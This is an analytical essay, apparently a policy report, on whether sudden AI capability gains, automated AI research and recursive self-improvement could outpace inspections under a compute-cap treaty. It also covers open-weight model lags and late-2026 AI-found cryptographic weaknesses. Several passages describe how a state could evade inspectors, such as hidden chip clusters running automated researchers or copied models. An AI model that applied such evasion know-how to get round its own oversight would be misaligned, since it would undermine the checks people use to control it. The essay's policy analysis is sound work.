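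Repeated attempts can make the change more abrupt. Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% then raises the chance of at least one success from about 2.6% to 99.7%. Searching for software flaws or for a proof that a computer can check works somewhat like this, but an attack whose first failure alerts the target does not. The formula also leaves out a capable model's ability to notice and correct its mistakes, which helps it complete long tasks sooner than the table implies.

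How much capability gains increase the temptation to cheat on restraint depends on which tasks confer power. The chance that one period of cheating brings a decisive lead could rise sharply as AI gets better at completing whole projects, even if average test scores barely move.

### Task length and the pace of progress

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this. It times people on tasks, mostly in software, to estimate a model's time horizon, usually the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic notes that time horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

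Small gains in reliability can greatly increase a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. If a model makes fatal errors at a steady rate, a four-minute time horizon means it has an 84% chance of getting through each minute's worth of work. A 90-minute horizon requires 99.2%, and a 12-hour horizon 99.9%. Claude models reached roughly these horizons in 2024, 2025 and 2026. By this calculation, reliability per minute rose by less than one percentage point from 2025 to 2026, while the time horizon grew eightfold.

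The change in doubling time matters a lot for inspections. Between six-monthly inspections, the time horizon grows 1.8× if it doubles every seven months and 2.8× if it doubles every four. IFP, an American think tank, still cites a doubling time of roughly seven months from METR's January 2026 figures, but that rate may describe the longer-term trend.

The measure is also limited by the length of the available tasks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, and said this was near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Those tasks could not distinguish a model with a horizon of 40 hours from one with a horizon of 400. An inspectorate would need much longer tasks before models could complete them, and would have to pay people to do each one for comparison.

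### Did Claude Mythos break the trend?

A single test can make steady progress look like a jump, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is based on the single scale of ability from Ho and colleagues, which rests on this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how quickly scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Suppose α is 5 and the best models keep improving by 0.55 points a year. Their scores on one test could then go from 0.4% to 6%, 50% and 94% in successive years, although their ability had improved by the same amount each time. Combining easy and hard tests largely removes this effect.

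Ho and colleagues also used the scale to look for past accelerations, and found that progress among the best models sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. METR's data suggest a similar change in the same year. The likely cause is the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, though the best fit puts the change some months before the first of these models came out. Ho and colleagues' method is designed to detect changes in speed like this one, and a single jump followed by a return to the old pace would be harder to identify with it.

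The next possible break came with Claude Mythos. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models have set a new, higher trend in capability, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Both could be right, because the two organisations may have measured different things. IFP describes Mythos as a significant jump in cybersecurity, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems. An index that averages over many subjects could miss much of a jump in one of them. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that some Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. Alternatively, Anthropic may have mistaken noise for a new trend, or Epoch AI may have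 had too few results from recent models to detect one. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, detection took about four times as long when the data were noisier.

The disagreement is a problem for a treaty whichever side is right. Two capable organisations could not agree, even months later, on whether one of the world's best-known models had broken the trend. Rival states would have stronger motives to disagree and less data to share. States might do better to agree in advance on separate measures for the abilities that worry them most, such as cyberattack, than to rely on an overall index.

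### Sudden to whom?

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of when outsiders first see it. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Mathematicians outside the company saw hundreds of results on the same day.

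The improvement may have looked gradual inside OpenAI. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. If earlier versions had managed 2% and then 5%, staff would have seen a steady rise, while outsiders saw only the latest result. A proof is also either complete or not, so gradual gains in reasoning could have produced a rapid increase in finished proofs. But the release would look the same if the ability had appeared suddenly in training. Only the scores of earlier versions on the same problems could show which happened.

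If progress inside the company was gradual, regular access to its unreleased models would have given inspectors several small surprises instead of one large one. Inspectors who test only released models see progress in steps whose size depends on the company's release schedule. A state that keeps its best models secret could make those steps as large as it liked.

### What inspectors could know before the next step

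Suppose inspectors have to decide whether to let a cap rise from 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If they knew the developer's training method and the results of its smaller runs, they could forecast the new model's loss quite well. The loss would change very little. On the curve Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, 20% more compute removes less than 2% of the avoidable error. Most such steps would therefore not cross a threshold of the kind Du and colleagues found, and a model that did cross one would probably land just beyond it, where the new ability is still weak.

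This is a good argument for small steps, but it assumes that the rest of the training method stays the same. Wei and colleagues point out that better data can make an ability appear with less compute, and Snell and colleagues saw this in two series of models that differed only in their data. Inspectors would therefore have to forecast again whenever the developer changed its data or methods, even if the cap stayed the same.

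They could make reasonable forecasts for abilities that current models already show in part, if results on the relevant test are predictable. For a known danger that no model yet shows, they could train current models on examples of it and look for early signs, although making a model more dangerous is itself a risk. They could also estimate how reliably the new model would complete each step of a known attack. They could not predict which of two similar training runs would succeed if chance still mattered at that size, or foresee an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

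Testing during the run would reduce this uncertainty. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and inspectors could examine each one and stop the run if an unexpected ability appeared. This would require far more access than counting chips does, including access to the model itself, which a state worried about espionage might refuse. Mid-run tests would also miss abilities the developer added afterwards by teaching the finished model to reason for longer or giving it new tools.

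## Could AI that improves AI outrun the checks?

Two states planning a compute cap would rely on rates of software progress from years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems that can do AI research could make those rates obsolete. If these systems designed and built their own more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, progress could accelerate. An interval between inspections that was safe when the states signed could then become dangerously long, even if neither broke a rule.

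The scenario that matters most for a cap is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of chips stays the same. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the loop with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. By then the easiest ideas have been used, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month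 and a half, and each later doubling is quicker still.

Researchers summarise this balance in one number, the returns to software research, or r. Let R be all the research effort spent so far and S the efficiency of the software. Then

S = R^r

so doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them. Research effort per month, dR/dt, is then proportional to S, and in suitable units

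dR/dt = R^r

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r). At r = 1 this factor is 1, so every doubling takes the same time and efficiency grows exponentially. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Above r = 1, the doublings get shorter, each taking 0.89 times as long as the last at r = 1.2 and 0.71 times as long at r = 2.

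For any r above 1, these shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, so in the model, efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes six months, that date is about 20 months away at r = 2 and 55 months away at r = 1.2. Real software has limits, and r would have to fall as software approached them. But Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above the level of the first AIs that can do research. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations on the way to adulthood, while the largest training runs when they wrote used close to 10^26 FLOP. That suggests AI learning could become much more efficient.

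The table shows how much software efficiency would improve in each six-month verification period, if the first doubling takes six months.

| Verification period | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 2 | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.9× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 2.0× | 2.5× | 12× |
| 4 | 1.4× | 2.0× | 2.9× | no limit |
| 5 | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.6× | no limit |
| 6 | 1.3× | 2.0× | 5.2× | no limit |

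If the states halved the cap at every check, they would cancel out software progress in the first period whatever the value of r, but at r = 2 they would have to divide the cap by 12 in the third. They could inspect more often instead, but at r = 2 they would have to inspect every eight days by the tenth doubling to hold growth between checks to a factor of two. At r = 1.2, the tenth doubling would still take about two months, which inspectors could probably manage.

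In this model, the pace of progress is inversely proportional to the time left before progress becomes infinitely fast. Inspectors who wait until the pace has doubled therefore have half their original time left, whatever r is. That is ten months at r = 2 and more than two years at r = 1.2. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubled pace took two to three months to show up in test scores. Inspectors with ten months left could therefore notice this kind of acceleration, but they would have little time to renegotiate a treaty.

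None of this requires a sudden discovery. Eth and Davidson stress that ordinary improvements are enough if they feed back into research.

### The first automated researchers

Progress could also speed up at the outset because AI researchers would vastly outnumber human ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how many there might be. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies.

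This assumes that an AI as good as a human expert costs no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such AIs might have to reason at great length to match an expert. Ten million copies might then do only as much work as a few thousand people, at least until the software became more efficient.

If the workforce grew that much, they guess the time to double software efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two. This could break a treaty even if r is below 1. With a first doubling of one month and an r of 0.7, efficiency would still grow about 30-fold in a little under a year before it slows. The first two checks after full automation could then be the hardest, and an agreement that survived them would become easier to keep.

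### Is r above or below 1?

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They often measure effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field.

For image recognition, Eth and Davidson report an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These figures mostly leave out post-training and improvements in what AI can do at all, each of which might double r. Eth and Davidson therefore guess that r is between about 1 and 4, though they are very unsure.

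Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, one to 0.38. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from today's pace, AI progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months.

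That calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of discovery. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the speed, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the speed, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration in about 23 months instead of 17. Duplication would lengthen that further.

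The estimates of r have other weaknesses, some of which Chan and colleagues list themselves. Counting authors measures research effort crudely, and a count that leaves out neighbouring fields, or includes too many of them, could push r either way. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one. Economists have tested these equations against industries that grow by a few percent a year, but nobody has tested them at anything close to the growth rates of an intelligence explosion.

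A deeper objection is that, in the equations, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli notes that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a chip produces on those tasks.

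Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both capability and efficiency are above 1. If only efficiency improves, AIs become very productive at some tasks, but people still slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips run no more AI researchers than before, and these have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that sample from the uncertainty in these estimates.

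The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. This disagreement, which also makes a compute cap hard to set, is therefore the main reason nobody can say whether software progress would lead to an explosion.

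Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need to run experiments and train new models. A shortage for either purpose could stop the loop, so 49% is probably too high if compute is seriously limited.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If chips are already scarce, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them.

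The queue gets worse the larger an experiment has to be to be informative. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for large training runs and for experiments in the same proportion. A company that used the saving to build a more capable model would need more ambitious experiments to improve on it. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

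Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about small experiments. If a laptop were enough to train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments at that level. Researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and a big automated workforce might learn to make better predictions and run fewer pointless experiments. Neither side has much direct evidence.

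Ho also argues that estimates of r treat all past software progress as the result of research, when much of it may have come from growing training runs, which kept increasing the Transformer's advantage. That source of progress would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

This correction could be large enough to move r from above 1 to below it. Forethought estimated that software efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven if training runs had stayed small. If the same proportion held elsewhere, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.75, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. This rough calculation is very uncertain because the 13-month figure comes from a long extrapolation.

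Ho also thinks that some estimates of r are too low, because they assume software progress of 3× a year when the true rate is probably nearer 10×. Given both corrections, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but does not rule it out. Researchers might find methods that work very well without more training compute, though Ho suspects these are rare, since people would already have found them. AI systems might also improve training data by building practice tasks for their successors, which might depend less on the size of the training run. Ho thinks there is about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a year after AI research is automated.

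Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Ho would like researchers to test past innovations at larger scales and measure software progress when people are plentiful but chips are scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

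Training time is another limit. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a company that needed a full run for each generation could produce only about two generations between six-monthly inspections, which would help inspectors considerably. But a company can also improve an existing model with more post-training, and more efficient training could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how large either effect could be.

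Data could also run short, because internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond about 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research works this way too, because an AI can change some code and test whether a small model trains faster. Biology is harder because experiments on living cells can't run much faster than the cells grow and respond. Progress might therefore accelerate first in software and mathematics, and a state worried mainly about biological weapons would then have longer to react than one worried about cyberattacks.

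### How much of the research AI already does

The best public evidence comes from results Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic has an obvious stake in the subject, but it included several caveats.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

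Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same code for training a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3× faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52× faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as improvements in real training. They are better evidence of how quickly Claude overtook people at one narrow kind of research.

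In a third, more open-ended test, Anthropic had Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

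Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best from April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are improving, but the 20% figure is the better guide to whether they could take over from a good researcher.

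Later figures suggest the change has continued. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Partial automation speeds up research less than these numbers might suggest, because the remaining work still takes time. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Automating 80% would make it five times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because people can move to the tasks AI does worst. Eth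 and Davidson note that with 95% of tasks automated, the remaining 5% would get 20 times as much human effort as before.

The timing of the last few percent therefore matters. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, according to IFP, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP judged in August 2026 that evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that the effect on the pace of AI development is much less clear. If ideas became harder to find as quickly as the workforce grew, full automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

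### Has the loop started to sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little good evidence that AI made engineers faster. If research staff at Anthropic now produce four times as much as they would without AI, that is a gain of about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Reaching 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

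The result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has improved. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. If software has improved 10× a year, as Ho thinks, while research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop is already sustaining itself. That conclusion is probably too dramatic, because the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate and research effort has lately grown much faster as companies run more AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

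Epoch AI's index shows no recent speed-up, but that doesn't settle the question either, because a loop only slightly above the threshold would at first speed up too slowly for anyone to notice. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, because better models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. An inspectorate that measured the gain at 9% would need to measure it again soon.

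They expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which could produce a spurt of progress instead of an explosion. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI cut the second stage's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double, and further gains would have to come from the first stage. A spurt could still make one verification period unusually dangerous, and states could not easily tell at the time whether the spurt was about to end.

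### Research without a large training run

A compute cap rests on the assumption that a state has to train a large new model to get ahead. Once a model can do AI research, running it may be enough. Barnett warns that just running such models, which takes far less hardware than training, could drive rapid progress in algorithms.

Suppose a state hides 100 chips that each generate 500 tokens a second. By the conversion Chan and colleagues use, the chips would do the work of about 8,600 researchers, or about 860 on their most cautious figure. This requires an expert-level model that takes no more computing power to run than current models, and no such model exists yet. If one did, a cluster too small for a large training run could do the work of more researchers than many AI companies employ.

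How much that staff could achieve depends on how many chips useful experiments need, which is disputed. If experiments need thousands of chips, the hidden researchers could not test their ideas, and a limit on large clusters would still hold them back. If small experiments are enough, they could make real progress, and the state could take the resulting algorithms to a declared data centre. There, with inspectors watching, it would train a model at the cap and get a far better one than its rival. In either case, the state would have to divide a small cluster between running the hidden AIs and running their experiments.

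The state might not need to hide anything, because a cap on training compute does not limit how much it runs its existing models. It could use its largest declared data centres for automated research without breaking the agreement. The first sign of the resulting jump in capability might be a permitted model that was far more capable than expected.

Inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for to see the acceleration coming. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research AI produces, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. Current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what companies must measure. Rival states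 would find it harder to get these figures from each other, for the same reasons that states resist intrusive inspections.

Banning research by people would not solve the problem. Barnett's preferred regime restricts research that would undermine the cap, and it relies partly on how few people can do that research. Governments could interview them regularly and notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. AI systems that do research have no careers for governments to track, and a state can copy them. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary hard drive, so a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

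For this reason, Barnett wants governments to stop anyone from training a model that can substantially help to build dangerous ones, even if the model itself is not dangerous. Models may be close to that line, since Anthropic's were already completing a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026. A cap on future training runs would leave those models in use.

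## Would a sudden lead be decisive?

A state whose AI suddenly becomes much better than its rival's still has to turn that ability into power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. A treaty could fail over a much smaller advantage, because a state may cheat if it expects to leave just one rival unable to recover.

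A jump in AI ability produces this kind of advantage only if:

- the leader is ahead in abilities that matter in a conflict, and not just on tests
- the lead lasts long enough to use
- the leader has some means of using it against a rival, such as a new weapon or a way into its computer networks
- the rival cannot respond by catching up, defending itself or retaliating.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949 met only some of these conditions. The Soviet Union had no bomb and no good defence against one. But the United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946, the Soviet army could threaten western Europe, and American leaders did not want another war. They never used the monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb programme.

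Bostrom thought the speed of AI progress would largely determine whether one project got far ahead of the others. If a project went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, it would probably finish before its nearest competitor had begun the same transition. If the transition took many years, several projects would probably complete it at about the same time. At speeds in between, either outcome would be possible.

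### What a leader could do

Cyberattacks are the quickest way to use a lead in AI, because they need no new factories. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also sees a sharp change, and titled one publication *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

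Rivals have noticed the advances in US models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

The worst case is an attack that leaves a rival unable to strike back. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper by Mitre and Predd (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, discusses a cyberattack of this kind as one of the "wonder weapons" that advanced AI might produce. AI could also speed up research on physical weapons, for example by designing better drones or finding new ways to detect submarines.

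A lead in AI research itself could be the most dangerous kind, because it might grow. Suppose two states have the same chips, but one fully automates its AI research three months before the other. If software efficiency initially takes six months to double, the standard equations for recursive self-improvement give the leader the following advantage in efficiency, depending on r, the returns to software research.

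| Months since the leader automated its research | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 12 | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 18 | 1.2× | 1.4× | 4.9× |

The follower is always three months behind. That delay matters less over time at r = 0.7, but eventually matters a great deal at r = 2. The calculation leaves out copying, which would help the follower, and anything the leader did to hold the follower back.

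### What stands in the way

Most military power is physical, and AI may speed up research much more than construction. If a new weapon normally takes four years of research and six years of testing, production and training, doing the research ten times as fast would cut the total from ten years to 6.4. A rival three months behind in AI would have plenty of time to respond.

Mitre and Predd note that new technologies have seldom changed the military balance immediately, with nuclear weapons a rare exception. How well armed forces adopt a technology usually matters more than who gets it first. This pattern is less reassuring for software, since a military could install a better program on the drones and missiles it already has.

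Nuclear retaliation is a bigger obstacle. Even a few surviving warheads could destroy the leader's largest cities, so a disarming attack has to work almost perfectly. If a rival has five missile submarines at sea and the leader has a 90% chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all five is only 59%. To reach 99%, the leader would need a 99.8% chance of sinking each submarine, and it could hardly test in advance whether it had achieved this.

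AI might eventually make it feasible to disable a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, by tracking submarines or breaking into the systems that transmit launch orders. The rival could respond by sending more submarines to sea or by letting commanders fire without orders, although that would make an accidental war more likely. Nuclear weapons also protect a state much better against conquest than against smaller losses, such as a rival reading its diplomats' messages, because no sane government would start a nuclear war over those.

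Secrets also leak. Security assessments reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 on RAND's scale for AI security (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A spy who steals a finished model gets its abilities without needing the chips to train it. A rival can also copy some abilities by distillation, which American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

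### How long leads last

The best public evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are Chinese, so they also give a rough idea of how far Chinese laboratories are behind American ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each major open-weight model was behind the first publicly available proprietary model to score as well on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

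The gap has varied but has not clearly shrunk. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. The best open-weight model in cyber ability is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds it comparable to the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier.

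The longer estimates probably deserve more weight here, because cyber ability has direct military uses and developers can't easily train a model on test questions they have never seen.

If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, a model with a three-month lead can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival can, and one with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long. Either lead would be useful to a state, but neither looks like enough to overpower a nuclear rival. In Mozilla's figures, task length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, though Raschka's data gives little reason to expect that.

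These comparisons could understate or overstate the American lead. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lead longer. A Chinese company may have a private model better than its best public one, which would make the lead shorter. Followers have also been catching up with leaders who sell access to their models and publish some of their methods. A state that kept its best model entirely secret might stay ahead for longer, since nobody could distil it without access.

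### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Late in 2026, AI companies found a strategically important ability that surprised most people. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or describe their methods.

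A state that could secretly break a rival's encryption might read its military plans or get into its networks. It could also read old messages it had already copied, even if the rival later adopted better encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government secrets, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

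The findings were less sudden for people inside the companies. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected.

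Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the public heard only on 2 December, when the NSA called for faster upgrades and cited private disclosures by AI companies.

The findings fall short of a decisive advantage in at least two ways. First, the companies had not broken encryption in practice. VandeHei reports that they believed they plausibly could with enough compute, so a usable attack still required more work. Second, the joint statement says that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

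Governments and companies had already begun switching to those standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer as saying that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

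Having a fix ready was partly luck. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and the replacement encryption they developed happened to avoid the weaknesses that AI found. A power grid or a missile defence system is unlikely to have a tested replacement. Even the new encryption may not stay safe for ever. In separate research that week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards. The attack is not practical, but Otto reports that it left the company somewhat less confident that the mathematics behind those standards will hold up over the long run.

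The separate discoveries are evidence that a lead in one ability may be short. If finding such a weakness mainly requires a good enough model, any laboratory that gets one and looks in the right place may find it too. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, recruit from many of the same places and build similar models, so one keeping up with the other is weak evidence of how soon a Chinese laboratory would follow.

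The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses or how far apart the discoveries were. A gap of two weeks would leave little time to exploit a private discovery, whereas four months might be enough to read many secrets. Somebody else may have found the weaknesses first and told nobody.

If the models used for the discoveries existed by August 2026, a foreign laboratory three months behind would have an equally good model in November, and one seven months behind would have one in March 2027. These dates are rough, and the true ones could be later because the published gaps are measured from a model's release and these models were unreleased.

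The American response may itself have shortened the lead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic had been waiting since October. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese version of the story, mentions an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. It also reports that Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects American restrictions to fail because foreign companies can do the same research and nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery.

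But the episode gives some support to people who worry about hidden leads. The work stayed secret from the public for months, and outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese intelligence knew. VandeHei reports that some American officials feared China might steal it. Reuters reports that the NSA is now considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Under such a rule, the agency could learn of the next weakness long before anyone else and decide whether to repair it or use it.

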